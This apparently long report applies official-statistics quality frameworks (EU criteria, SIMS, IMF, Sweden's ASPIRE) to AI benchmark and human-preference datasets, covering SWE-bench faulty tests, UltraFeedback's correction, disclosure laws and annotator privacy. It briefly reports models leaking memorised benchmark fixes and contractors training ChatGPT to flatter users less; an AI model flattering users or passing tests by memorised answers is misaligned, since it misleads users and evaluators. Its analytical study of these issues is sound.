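At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks for OpenAI, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. In 35.5 per cent of the tasks, the hidden tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task's tests required a function named "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the description. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for work that wasn't in the description. One task described a single bug, but its tests covered three because the original programmer had fixed all three at once.

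SWE-bench Verified was itself a correction of the original SWE-bench. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 that it considered sound. The review missed at least 82 faulty tasks, so a dataset labelled "verified" still needs an estimate of its remaining errors.

The 2026 audit looked only at tasks that models failed, so it could find tests that reject correct solutions but was unlikely to find tests that accept wrong ones. Corrections based on such an audit would nearly always raise scores, and the mean revision would be positive because of how the auditors chose the tasks. A fairer audit would add a random sample of the tasks that models passed.

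OpenAI also has an interest in the result, since it sells models that the test ranks. But it published its examples so others can check them, and its audit found leakage in its own model as well as its competitors'. SWE-bench Pro, the replacement OpenAI suggested, showed fewer and milder signs of leakage, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. But part of that test is also public, so leakage will probably make it less useful over time too.

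### A correction that reverses a ranking

Suppose a test has 500 items and 30 faulty keys. Two models have already taken it, and the developer has saved their answers.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 470 sound items | 453 | 456 |
| Answers that match the 30 faulty keys | 12 | 4 |
| Original score | 465 (93.0%) | 460 (92.0%) |
| Answers that match the 30 corrected keys | 14 | 22 |
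| Corrected score | 467 (93.4%) | 478 (95.6%) |

Model A led by one percentage point before the correction and trailed by 2.2 points after it. The ranking changed because the faulty keys had lowered the other model's score much more than Model A's, which nobody could have predicted from the 6 per cent error rate.

Model A's answers matched wrong keys on 12 items, and these matches are worth examining. Model A may have memorized the answer file, or it may have reproduced a popular misconception that the person who wrote the key also held. The new keys also need checking, because eight of the 11 items in Model B's new lead come from the 30 items whose keys changed.

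The scores rose by 0.4 and 3.6 points, so the mean revision is +2.0 points. Publishing this figure for every correction would help readers judge how far to trust the next set of scores. The developer should publish the old and new scores side by side and name the version of the test each time. Otherwise someone will compare Model B's 95.6 per cent with another model's score on the old keys. The correction takes little work if the answers were saved, because a program can mark them again even if the company has withdrawn the model.

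### Correcting a file after training

At least one public preference dataset has had a documented correction. UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from GPT-4, originally gave 2,628 replies the maximum overall score of 10, though many should have received a 1. After the data company Argilla pointed out the problem, the dataset's owners corrected it in December 2023. They changed the score to 1 where a reply's more detailed ratings were very low, left it at 10 where those ratings were high, and had the doubtful cases rated again. They explained the change on the dataset's download page.

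That was an error in the strict sense, because the recorded score wasn't the one the rater had given. Correcting human preferences is harder. If an annotator chooses A in March and B in June, the June answer isn't necessarily a correction, since people often contradict their own earlier choices. A developer should overwrite a label only if there is evidence of a mistake, such as a software fault or a misread instruction. Otherwise the developer should keep both answers as separate ratings.

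By the time UltraFeedback's owners corrected the file, the company Hugging Face had already used the earlier version to train and release a language model, Zephyr, which the correction did not change. Official statistics have no real equivalent of this problem. A central bank that sets interest rates using a bad employment figure cannot undo that decision, but the next economist to look up the figure gets the revised one. A trained model keeps the influence of the old labels in millions or billions of numerical settings, and no one can find the faulty settings and replace them. The dependable remedy is to retrain from a version of the model that never used those labels.

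If a developer uses the affected model to rate replies for a new dataset, the model's mistakes may also enter that dataset, even if it shares no faulty records with the first. A correction on the first dataset's download page won't reach the people who use the second.

A developer would need a list of every model trained on each version of a dataset, including reward models and models used as judges, much as a carmaker issuing a recall needs to know which cars have the faulty part. Before fully retraining a large model, the developer could train two small reward models, one on the old labels and one on the corrected ones, and count how often they choose different replies. If their choices differ on very few pairs, the developer may reasonably keep the large model as it is and publish the result.

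## Access to the data and gaps in its documentation

UltraFeedback's users could find out about its correction because the dataset has a public download page. Most preference data has no such page. The company that ordered the comparisons keeps them private, and outsiders learn only what it publishes about how annotators made them.

### Access, clarity and confidentiality

Article 12 treats accessibility and clarity as one criterion, but Eurostat's *European Statistical System handbook for quality and metadata reports* (2020) defines them separately. Accessibility covers how users can obtain the data, including the price and any registration. Clarity covers the metadata (information about the data and their quality) and whether users can understand it.

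Public access to a dataset and documentation of how it was made don't always go together. Anyone can download Anthropic's helpful-harmless comparisons, but each consists only of a chosen and a rejected conversation, with no date, annotator ID or strength of preference. OpenAI never released the comparisons behind InstructGPT, but its paper describes in some detail the people who made them.

Confidentiality protects the people and businesses that the data describe. Article 2 of the European Union's regulation makes it a general principle, separate from the seven quality criteria. Under Article 3, data are confidential if they allow anyone to identify a person or business, directly from a name or address or indirectly from other details. If an office collects confidential data for statistics, Article 20 bars it from using them for anything else unless the person has unambiguously agreed.

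In a survey, the person who needs protection is usually the respondent, but preference data can expose the user who wrote the prompt, anyone mentioned in it, and the annotator.

### The European quality report

European statistics offices write their quality reports to a common template, the Single Integrated Metadata Structure, which has 19 main headings and 80 subheadings. An office that fills it in once can produce two reports. The user report covers all 19 headings and helps readers decide whether the statistics suit their purpose. The producer report has fewer headings but more detail, including 24 subheadings missing from the user report, ten of them on accuracy. The template also includes 16 indicators with fixed formulas, such as the non-response rate and the average size of revisions.

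Article 12 obliges member states to report on the quality of the data they send to Eurostat, but a 2023 European Commission recommendation only "invites" them to use the template (Morente-Oria 2025, *SIMS*).

One of the 16 indicators measures the documentation itself:

metadata completeness rate = fields provided / fields applicable

A dataset owner who fills in nine of 12 fields scores 75 per cent. If the owner declares one of the three empty fields inapplicable, the score rises to 82 per cent without any new information. The score also doesn't depend on the content of the answers. The handbook reprints some weak entries from real reports as a warning, including one from Statistics Netherlands that reads only "Not available" under "Quality documentation".

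### Twelve fields for a preference dataset

In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) searched the public documents of six families of language models for answers to ten questions about their goals and feedback data. The table draws on that survey and on the datasets' own papers. Its middle column gives the closest heading in the European template.

| What an auditor would look for | European heading | Examples of what owners have published |
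|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Data collection | The final version for InstructGPT; the exact wording for Community Alignment |
| Recruitment | Source data | Upwork and Scale AI for InstructGPT; Mechanical Turk, then Upwork, for Anthropic's data |
| Whom the annotators represent | Statistical population | Census targets for PRISM's British and American samples |
| Pay | None; closest is cost and burden | £9 an hour for PRISM; $28 to $90 for Community Alignment |
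| Number of annotators | Source data | About 40 for InstructGPT; 3,603 for Community Alignment |
| Drop-outs and removals | Unit non-response | About half of all annotations excluded from HelpSteer2 |
| Dates of labelling | Reference period | Two waves for Community Alignment, in April–May and September–October 2025 |
| Individual labels | Microdata access | Released for PRISM and MultiPref |
| Agreement | Measurement error | 72.6% for InstructGPT; kappa of 0.890, after filtering, for HelpSteer3 |
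| Filtering | Data validation | Anthropic left out the weakest preferences |
| Removal of personal details | Confidentiality: data treatment | OpenAI filtered out InstructGPT prompts with such details |
| Known errors | Data revision | UltraFeedback's correction of 2,628 scores |

The table makes the field look better than it is, because it takes the best examples for each row from different datasets and relies heavily on old projects. Chalkidis found no further information on how OpenAI recruited annotators or chose prompts for GPT-4 and later models. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic says that several "data work platforms" engage and manage the workers. For Gemini, Chalkidis found nothing on the volume of preference data or on filtering. These gaps exist partly because documents for newer models concentrate on test results and new abilities and seldom describe the feedback process again.

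A few sentences of documentation can settle questions that no analysis of the labels could. In the Community Alignment project, Zhang and colleagues told annotators to give their own opinion and to ignore what "the company or others might value", so the labels are meant to measure individual taste. For InstructGPT, by contrast, OpenAI tended to reject applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75 per cent of the time, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026). InstructGPT's labels therefore shouldn't be read as a sample of public opinion.

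Zhang and colleagues also report how unevenly the work was spread, with a median of 26 conversations per annotator and a maximum of 249. An analyst needs such figures to estimate the design effect. But in describing recruitment, they identify the supplier only as a machine learning data labelling platform. This is a gap because data quality differs so much between platforms.

Readers can misunderstand a published fact. OpenAI sorted its prompts by whether customers or hired annotators wrote them, and the hired annotators ranked the replies to both kinds. Chalkidis instead reports that OpenAI collected preferences on about 10,000 prompts from hired annotators and 41,000 from customers, and wonders how customers could have compared replies without guidelines or training. Since even someone who set out to study the documentation can misread it, an auditor should test its clarity by asking a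 few outsiders to explain the dataset in their own words.

### Datasheets and similar proposals

AI researchers have proposed their own documentation templates. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues suggested that every dataset should come with a datasheet, like the ones manufacturers supply with electronic components. Its questions cover the dataset's purpose, contents, collection, processing, uses, and maintenance. The maintenance questions come closest to a statistical office's revision policy, since they cover whether the owner will correct errors and keep old versions available.

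In the same year, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for language data, which describe the people who produced the text and, separately, the people who annotated it. CrowdWorkSheets, which Mark Díaz and colleagues published in 2022, suits preference data best. Its questions cover how the developer worded the task, chose the annotators and the platform, analysed disagreement, and turned individual answers into the released label.

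These templates cover much of what a European quality report contains, and CrowdWorkSheets includes more questions about annotators than the European template does. They differ from the European template mainly in how they treat numbers. A datasheet may include a question about whether the data contain errors, which the owner can answer with a paragraph, whereas the European template calls for a non-response rate and supplies the formula. Readers can therefore compare one European report with another.

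Use of such templates is inconsistent. In 2020, R. Stuart Geiger and colleagues examined 164 papers that trained programs to classify tweets. They checked whether each paper reported who had labelled the data, what instructions the labellers received, whether several people labelled the same items, and how closely they agreed. Papers varied widely in how much of this they reported. The study is dated, since it predates nearly all the datasets in the table.

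In a 2024 paper, Xinyu Yang, Weixin Liang and James Zou analysed 7,433 dataset descriptions on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86 per cent had descriptions with every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9 per cent of those that nobody had downloaded. Owners may improve a description once a dataset becomes popular, so this difference doesn't show that good documentation attracts users.

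Also in 2024, Eshta Bhardwaj and colleagues assessed 60 datasets published between 2021 and 2023 in the datasets track of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They found the documentation weakest on environmental footprint, ethical considerations and data management. NeurIPS asks authors in this track to document their datasets, so the documentation was probably better than average. None of the three studies looked specifically at preference data.

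### What companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the newest edition of the best-known survey of AI companies' transparency, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Three indicators concern human feedback fairly directly: the main sources of new human-generated data, the instructions given to the people who made it, and those people's pay, location and legal protection. The average score was 40.69 out of 100, with a range from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM. Training data was among the topics the companies disclosed least about.

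The average was 58 in the previous edition, but the two figures are not strictly comparable. Wan and colleagues rewrote the indicators and added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, and they didn't publish scores on the old indicators alongside the new ones. A statistics office would mark a break in the series. Some of the fall is clearly real, because they found that some companies had stopped disclosing certain information. AI21 Labs, for example, gave figures for its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

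The index measures disclosure, not quality, so a company could score well by fully describing poor data. A rising score also may not mean that companies describe their annotators better, because part of the improvement in 2024 came from companies stating that they used no human labour to create training data.

Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, also reviewed 13 providers in 2026. Its researchers read more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). They found that providers had begun to discuss the effects of AI on entry-level jobs but had published no research on labour sourcing or the abuse of workers.

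### A disclosure rule from survey researchers

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) has long expected pollsters to publish their methods. In May 2026, *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a report by its AI task force (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), proposed additional disclosures for surveys that use AI. These proposals were written for AI in surveys, but they are easy to apply to human judgments in AI.

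A researcher who uses AI to ask questions, simulate respondents or process answers would have to disclose what the AI did, whether and how people checked it, and how many human respondents took part. Synthetic answers would need a clear label, and nobody could call them "participants" or use them alone as a "poll". An equivalent rule for preference data would require developers to report how many judgments came from people and how many from a model.

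The task force advises against reporting the number of AI instances because the instances aren't independent. The same reasoning applies to AI judges. A million preferences from one model are closer to a million labels from one annotator than to one label each from a million people.

For studies that others may want to reproduce, enhanced disclosures include the model version, dates of use, prompts and settings. Researchers who can't answer an item should explain why. This rule is better than a completeness rate because readers can judge the reason. An explanation such as "The vendor would not tell us" is informative, and a developer who has to write it may choose another vendor next time.

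Rothschild and colleagues also want companies that supply respondents to report how many surveys each participant completes, how long they take, how many participants drop out, and how the company checks that participants are real. The task force has no power over suppliers, so researchers would have to favour those that provide this information. When the task force published the proposals, AAPOR's members had yet to vote on the required disclosures.

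### Legal duties

Laws on training data in the European Union and California cover some human feedback, but they require little of what a quality report contains.

| Rule | Who it covers | Reach over human feedback | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants | Covers annotation and labelling explicitly | Due to apply from August 2026; EU negotiators provisionally agreed in May 2026 to delay it to December 2027 or, for AI in regulated products, August 2028 |
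| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose models | Summary of training content, including data from later stages such as alignment | In force since August 2025; older models have until August 2027 |
| California's AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians | Summary of training data, with fine-tuning and testing counted as training | In force since January 2026 |

Article 10 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a statistical standard. It requires providers to state their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent", look for gaps and biases, and use data that are sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The Act's list of technical documentation includes datasheets and labelling procedures, but that documentation goes to regulators, not the public. Article 10 also covers only high-risk systems, so a company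 that trains a general chatbot on human preferences has no obligations under it unless the chatbot counts as high-risk.

The training data summary required by Article 53 of the EU AI Act is public, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers that don't publish one. The official template covers broad sources of data, such as public datasets, web pages, users' interactions and synthetic data. It was designed largely to help copyright holders and others with a legal interest in the content, and it has no fields for the number of annotators, how far they agreed or the instructions they followed.

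California's law requires a high-level summary that includes the types of labels, when the data were collected, any cleaning, and whether the data contain personal information. For its preference data, a developer could probably comply with a sentence saying that contractors compared responses during a certain period. Neither that sentence nor the European summary would show how often the contractors agreed with each other.

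### Trade secrets

The strongest reason for keeping feedback data closed is that they are both valuable and private. A competitor who obtained a company's comparisons could train a similar reward model without paying for the labels. Detailed instructions show how a company wants its product to behave, and the mix of prompts may reveal what it plans to release next. xAI made a trade-secret argument when it sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025. In March 2026, a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued.

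The argument is sound for the comparisons and sometimes for the instructions, but weak for most of the other fields in the table. A competitor would gain little from learning, for example, that 800 annotators in six countries worked from March to May, that 9 per cent dropped out, and that annotators made the same choice 70 per cent of the time when shown a comparison again. Companies have also published more sensitive material, such as OpenAI's InstructGPT guidelines, without obvious harm. IBM's 95 points suggest that extensive disclosure is commercially possible, although IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may reward openness more than consumers do.

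Statistics offices already protect trade secrets in business surveys, which collect firms' sales and costs. They publish totals and withhold any figure that would expose a single firm. But these offices hold other people's secrets and have no stake in the results, whereas a developer decides which of its own facts are secret and might well include an embarrassing figure for annotator agreement.

### Private conversations

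Privacy is the harder part of the objection. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'* on 14 September that OpenAI was paying hundreds of contractors to review real ChatGPT conversations. The contractors read a user's prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation, summarise what they think the user wants, and rate and criticise several replies. Their instructions are to reward answers that are accurate, clear and "appropriately warm", and documents Cox saw show contractors training ChatGPT to flatter users less.

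Contractors don't see usernames. OpenAI uses software to remove personal details from conversations, but acknowledges that the software misses some. Contractors sometimes also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which can include where they live. Some users had asked ChatGPT not to share what they wrote.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that OpenAI did not answer when 404 Media asked where it told users that people might read their chats, and that it pointed to a help page only after 404 Media's article appeared. Anthropic told 404 Media that it also uses human review for users who switch on the relevant setting. Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that contractors on personalisation projects may see certain personal information.

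Constantin argues that a September 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice settles the question of notice. An EU agency had collected written comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors, then passed them to a consultancy with codes in place of names. The court held that the agency's duty to inform people applied when it collected the comments, whether or not the consultancy could identify anyone. By the same reasoning, any duty OpenAI has to inform ChatGPT users would not depend on whether a contractor can identify them. This doesn't establish that OpenAI's notice was inadequate, and no court has decided that question on the facts of this project.

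These reviews probably make the labels more relevant, because contractors judge replies to requests that people really made. But using real conversations also makes the data hard to publish. Prompts invented by annotators would be safer but less like real use.

### How statistics offices share confidential data

Statistics offices don't treat access as a choice between publishing everything and publishing nothing. They offer different versions of the data to different users.

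| Level | What users get | Equivalent for preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Tables and a quality report | Counts, dates, agreement and instructions, without conversations |
| Public use file | Anonymised individual records | Choices with broad annotator groups, without prompts or replies |
| Supervised research access | Detailed records under strict conditions | Conversations and labels that approved researchers can study in a secure setting |

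A public summary would work for almost any preference dataset, because it needs no private text.

Releasing an anonymised file takes more care, even without the conversations. Suppose a company has 3,600 annotators and records their country (five options), age group (six), gender (three), ethnicity (five) and education (four). There are 1,800 possible combinations of these characteristics, with an average of two people in each. Someone who knows that a colleague did this work might find the colleague's row and read their opinions on abortion or immigration. If the company releases only country and three broad age groups, there are 15 combinations, with an average of 240 people in each. This file is much safer, but an auditor can no longer use it to check whether education affected the labels.

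Article 23 of the European Union's regulation allows statistical offices to give researchers access to more detailed records for scientific work. Eurostat lets approved researchers use some of its most sensitive data only in a secure environment, where staff check the results before researchers can take them out. A developer could offer similar access to its preference and feedback data.

### Why free text is different

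Anonymisation works well on tables because a statistical office knows where the identifying details are. It can delete the column of names, replace exact ages with ranges and remove rare occupations. In a conversation, the same details can be anywhere. If 10,000 conversations each contain one name or address and software finds 99 per cent of these details, 100 conversations still expose someone's name or address.

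Removing every name isn't enough to keep users anonymous. In 2006, the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names. Reporters from the New York Times soon identified one of them, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, from her searches. Conversations with a chatbot are often longer and more personal than searches.

Changing the text can also make the labels harder to judge. A statistical office can replace "83" with "over 65" in a table of incomes without much harm. But if an 83-year-old asks about a medicine and an annotator marks one reply as dangerous, the exact age may be the reason. A researcher who sees only "over 65" could mistake a good label for an error.

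Supervised access solves part of this problem, because the text can stay in the secure setting and need not be fit for publication. But Article 23 limits access to data that can identify people only indirectly, so a developer following it would first have to remove names and addresses. Checking results is also harder. Staff can inspect a table of averages fairly quickly, but a paper on why annotators disagreed needs examples, and the researcher would have to invent ones similar to the real text.

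Users who allowed a company to use their conversations to improve its model may also not have consented to academic research. Still, when hundreds of contractors can read the conversations, privacy is a weak reason to refuse access to a few vetted researchers who would work under stricter rules.

The safest way to build a public dataset is to recruit people who know from the start that their conversations will be published, as PRISM did. A developer could have annotators label a sample of such conversations under the same instructions as its private data, then publish the sample in full. Outsiders could check how well the annotators applied the instructions and how often they agreed with each other. The sample would reveal less about the private conversations, because people who expect strangers to read their prompts probably ask fewer questions about their debts, illnesses and marriages.

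## What an audit would look like

Outsiders who can see a dataset still need a way to judge it. Statistical offices have several methods, from questionnaires that staff fill in themselves to interviews with outside experts.

### Self-assessment and peer review

Self-assessment is the cheapest method because the people who produce a statistic answer standard questions about its quality, and the office needs no outside help. Statistics Sweden, the national statistics office, reported the results of such a questionnaire to the government until 2008. The office stopped because people who assess themselves are biased, according to *A Third Application of ASPIRE for Statistics Sweden* (Biemer and Trewin, 2014). Sweden now uses self-assessment as a light check on all its official statistics. *The ASPIRE Review 2023* (Linacre, Penneck and Reedman, 2023) reports that it covered 363 statistical products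 in 2022.

In Europe, statisticians also review each other's offices. The European Commission's *Final report on the third round of the European Statistical System* (2024) describes 32 peer reviews between 2021 and 2023, covering 31 countries and Eurostat. Each office first answered a questionnaire and supplied supporting documents. A team of experts from outside the office then visited and interviewed staff, users and journalists. The team published its recommendations along with any objections from the office, and the office then drew up a plan with deadlines. Eurostat checks progress on these plans each year until the end of 2027.

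The reviewers made 581 recommendations to the 31 countries. Of these, 68 concerned failures to follow the Code of Practice, including 21 on professional independence. Only five of the 581 were about accuracy and reliability, and one was about coherence and comparability. The teams reviewed institutions and did not evaluate individual statistics, so these low numbers don't show that European statistics are nearly free of error. A similar review of an AI company could examine how it recruits annotators and who can overrule its data team, and the reviewers would not have to open a dataset.

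Different teams may also judge the same fault differently. The European Statistical System's *Annex on the harmonisation of results of the peer reviews* lists weak consistency between reports as one of the main problems of the previous round of peer reviews.

### The IMF's framework

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) depends on economic data from its member countries, and it assesses their statistical practices with its *Data Quality Assessment Framework* (2003). The framework covers prerequisites, such as legal backing and adequate staff, and five dimensions of quality: integrity, methodological soundness, accuracy and reliability, serviceability (which includes timeliness and consistency), and accessibility. Each dimension is divided into elements, and each element into indicators that an assessor can check. One indicator under accuracy, for example, is that a statistical office routinely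 assesses its source data for gaps in coverage, sampling error and response error. The assessor rates a practice as observed, largely observed, largely not observed or not observed, as the IMF Independent Evaluation Office abbreviates the ratings.

Under the framework, offices should study their revisions to improve their methods, and they should publish those studies. That makes the framework a better model than Article 12 for auditing a dataset whose owner may change the labels. Much of its section on methodological soundness would be hard to apply, however, because it compares a country's practice with internationally accepted standards, and developers have no accepted international definition of "helpful".

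### How ASPIRE works

The closest model for a dataset audit is ASPIRE (A System for Product Improvement, Review and Evaluation). Biemer, Trewin and colleagues explain in *ASPIRE* that Statistics Sweden has used the system since 2011, when the government demanded yearly evidence of quality after problems with the consumer price index and other statistics. Outside experts review a few important statistics in depth, concentrating on accuracy.

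Statistics Sweden's *A System for Product Improvement, Review and Evaluation, ASPIRE* (2021) sets out the scoring rules then in use. The experts first weight each source of error by how much it matters to the statistic: 1 (low), 2 (medium) or 3 (high). They then rate how well the office handles that source, from 1 to 10, on six criteria: available expertise, compliance with standards, knowledge of the accuracy needed and achieved, plans for improvement, results of improvements, and communication with users and data suppliers.

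score for one source = (10 / 6) × sum of its six ratings

overall score = Σ(score × weight) / Σ(weight)

The manual gives this example, with the ratings in the order above:

| Source of error | Weight | Six ratings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 2 | 5, 3, 3, 5, 1, 2 | 32 |
| Frame coverage (gaps in the list of people or businesses) | 2 | 5, 3, 3, 3, 1, 2 | 28 |
| Measurement | 2 | 7, 6, 3, 5, 1, 2 | 40 |
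| Non-response | 1 | 7, 5, 5, 4, 1, 3 | 42 |
| Data processing | 1 | 6, 4, 3, 6, 5, 2 | 43 |
| Model assumptions | 3 | 4, 4, 3, 6, 1, 1 | 32 |

The overall score is 35 out of 100. The score of 32 for sampling means that the staff have done little to understand and control sampling error, not that the error is large.

The staff first rate themselves using a checklist that describes what each rating requires. The experts read the documents, interview the staff and change any ratings they find unjustified. The staff can appeal. In later rounds, a high rating drops unless the staff have new evidence that they still deserve it.

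### ASPIRE's results

| Round | Average score |
|---|---|
| 1 (2011) | 54 |
| 3 (2013) | 59 |
| 5 (2015), original criteria | about 61 |
| 5 (2015), revised criteria | 56 |
| 7 (2017), revised criteria | 59.4 |

The averages cover slightly different sets of statistics. Scores rose quickly at first, partly because the easiest improvements came early. In the third round, Biemer and Trewin also noticed that most of the latest gain came from planning. One criterion covered both plans to reduce an error and success in reducing it, so staff could earn a high rating for a plan they never carried out.

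Biemer, Trewin and colleagues (2015), in *A Fifth Application of ASPIRE for Statistics Sweden*, split that criterion in two and required some data on effectiveness for a "good" rating on results. They scored the fifth round under both sets of criteria to show the effect of the change. The nine statistics reviewed in both the fourth and fifth rounds lost more than three points on average under the new criteria.

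By the seventh round, scores were rising by only about half a point a year. *A Seventh Application of ASPIRE for Statistics Sweden* (Biemer, Trewin and Kasprzyk, 2017) warns that a difference of two or three points may mean nothing, because another assessment could reasonably differ by that much. Sampling error had the highest average score, 73. Specification error, which arises when a survey measures the wrong concept, tied for the lowest at 55. The reviewers considered it a shortcoming that Statistics Sweden's recently adopted definition of accuracy left out specification error. The same omission would be serious for preference data, because developers often haven't defined what a label measures.

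In its 2021 manual, the office wrote that the government appreciated having numbers. Two years later, Linacre and colleagues asked officials, managers and staff what they needed, and none of them mentioned scores. Staff found the discussions useful but the detailed scoring burdensome. Since 2024 the experts have used four levels, with level 3 meaning fit for purpose. *A Thirteenth Application of ASPIRE for Statistics Sweden* (Carey, Linacre and colleagues, 2025) reviews four statistics this way and publishes no comparison between them because each faces different problems.

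### An audit of two public datasets

The audit below is an illustration written for this report. It applies the criteria of Article 12 to Anthropic's helpful-harmless data and to PRISM, using the owners' papers and download pages. Fitness depends on purpose, so the audit assumes that in late 2026 a developer wants to train a reward model for an English-language chatbot for the general public.

| Criterion and question | Anthropic's data | PRISM |
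|---|---|---|
| Relevance: do the comparisons concern what the chatbot will do? | Partly met. Workers asked for help with many tasks or tried to provoke harm, but they were not ordinary users | Partly met. Participants wrote their own prompts, but the researchers steered some conversations towards values and controversy |
| Accuracy, measurement: how large are the errors in the labels? | Cannot be judged. The researchers checked agreement on some 320 comparisons, but published no repeat ratings | Cannot be judged. The file has some accidental repeats, but the researchers planned none |
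| Accuracy, representation: do the annotators resemble the public? | Not met. The company chose workers for their writing and conversation | Partly met. The British and American samples roughly match the census; all participants speak English |
| Timeliness: how old are the judgments? | Not met. The replies come from models built before April 2022 | Not met. The judgments date from late 2023 |
| Punctuality: did the data appear on the promised date? | Cannot be judged without a promised date | Cannot be judged without a promised date |
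| Accessibility: can outsiders get the data? | Met. Anyone can download them | Met. Anyone can download them |
| Clarity: can outsiders understand the data? | Partly met. The paper explains the method, but rows have no date, worker code or strength of preference | Met. The owners describe the participants, the task and the fields |
| Comparability: can a user separate a change in taste from a change in method? | Not met. Models changed during collection, and the rows do not identify the worker or date | Partly met. Everyone did the same task within a short period, but people use the rating scale differently |
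| Coherence: can a user combine the data safely? | Partly met. The helpful and harmless parts work together, but they rest on workers' own definitions | Partly met. Codes link each person's ratings and survey answers, but the ratings record personal taste and not a shared rule |

An auditor would send these verdicts to the owners before publishing them, as the Swedish reviewers do, because the owners may have records that settle some of them. The auditor should also ask whether either file has changed since its release and, if so, which rows.

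The verdict on measurement error matters most, but public evidence can't settle it. Anthropic's researchers often disagreed with workers, but the workers were free to apply their own standards, so these disagreements aren't necessarily errors. Only Anthropic can find out how often workers contradicted their own earlier choices, and only if it kept the worker codes and any worker happened to judge the same pair twice. For PRISM, an outsider could already use the public file to count how often identical items received similar scores, which Ghafouri and colleagues didn't report.

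A different purpose would change the verdicts. For a study of how people disagreed about controversial subjects in 2023, PRISM would meet the criteria for relevance and timeliness. For a history of Anthropic's early training methods, the age of Anthropic's dataset would be the reason to use it. Adding up the verdicts would therefore be a mistake. PRISM does better on three of the nine questions and worse on none, but a developer who needs a large amount of training data might reasonably prefer Anthropic's dataset, which has about six times as many comparisons.

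### Trade-offs

Improving a dataset on one criterion often makes it worse on another, or uses money that could have gone elsewhere. The most common choice is between more labels for each pair and more pairs. For a win rate, the share of comparisons that a new model wins, the uncertainty is:

variance = (k × B + W) / N

Here N is the total number of labels, k is the number of labels per pair, B is the variance between pairs and W is the variance between people judging the same pair. Suppose half the pairs favour the new model and half the old one, and 84 per cent of people agree on the winner of each pair. Then B is about 0.116 and W about 0.134. A developer who buys 3,000 labels from different people can label 3,000 pairs once or 1,000 pairs three times. The standard error is 0.9 percentage points in the first case and 1.3 points in the second, so one label per pair is better for this purpose.

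Labeling each pair only once also leaves the developer with no evidence about disagreement. The developer can get that evidence with little loss of precision by labeling 2,400 pairs once and 300 pairs twice. The total is still 3,000 labels, and the standard error of the win rate stays below 1 point. The 300 double-labeled pairs also give an estimate of agreement with a standard error of about 2.6 points. In an answer key, however, each item has to be right, so extra labels per item may be worth more than extra questions.

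Checking takes time, and preference data age quickly. But a developer can't easily revise a trained model, so it makes sense to run some checks before training, especially for errors that could make a whole batch worthless, such as swapped columns or outdated instructions. Estimates of agreement or drift can often wait, because they usually affect the next batch more than this one.

Openness and privacy conflict most clearly over annotator codes. Outsiders can use the codes to measure consistency and see whether a few people did most of the work. But the codes also link one person's opinions across many conversations, and in PRISM, they also link those opinions to the person's survey answers. A developer who can't safely release the codes can still publish the number of labels per person and the rate of contradictions.

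### Checks that cost little

Almost any project can afford several useful checks. In a job of 10,000 comparisons, repeating 5 per cent of them adds 500 labels. If annotators make the same choice 70 per cent of the time, the standard error of that figure is about 2 percentage points, small enough to distinguish fairly steady annotators from people clicking at random.

Reading 50 randomly chosen rows takes an afternoon at most. If none has a fault, the true fault rate is probably below 6 per cent, an upper limit statisticians get by dividing 3 by the number of rows. A sample this small can miss rare errors, but it will usually reveal if a program has cut off the ends of long replies.

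Other checks require substantial work, such as contacting people who declined to take part, running old and new instructions side by side, and having specialists recheck answer keys. For business surveys, the Swedish reviewers suggest a version of the first check that takes less work: making intensive efforts to reach only a sample of the businesses that didn't respond. A labelling vendor could do the same with annotators who dropped out.

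### Other quality schemes

Article 12 is not the only possible starting point. Four other schemes cover matters it omits.

| Scheme | Designed for | What it adds | Main limit for preference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality framework for statistical algorithms | Statistics offices that use machine learning | Explainability, reproducibility, cost-effectiveness | Concentrates on the algorithm |
| Schenk and Kern's extension | The same offices | Fairness, and more attention to the data | Users must choose the groups and the definition of fairness |
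| ISO/IEC 5259 | Organisations that manage data for analytics and machine learning | Balance, diversity, auditability and management procedures | An organisation can follow it without publishing anything |
| BetterBench | Evaluation datasets | Repeatable scoring, tests of statistical significance, plans for retirement | Does not cover training data |

Wesley Yung and colleagues published the first of these quality frameworks in 2022. Reproducibility is its most useful addition, because a developer could test it by having new annotators label the same pairs and checking whether the resulting reward model changes. Puts and colleagues report that others have also proposed robustness, which requires a model to keep working when the population changes.

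Schenk and Kern (2024) argue in *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* that fairness should be a separate criterion, and that offices should consider accuracy for different groups as well as overall accuracy. Suppose a reward model predicts 72 per cent of people's choices correctly. That average could be made up of 74 per cent for a group that includes nine-tenths of users and 54 per cent for everyone else, which is barely better than a coin toss. In PRISM, the all-white sample picked a model that did worse for people who were not white, which supports their argument. None of the criteria in Article 12 would require an auditor to report such a difference in accuracy between groups.

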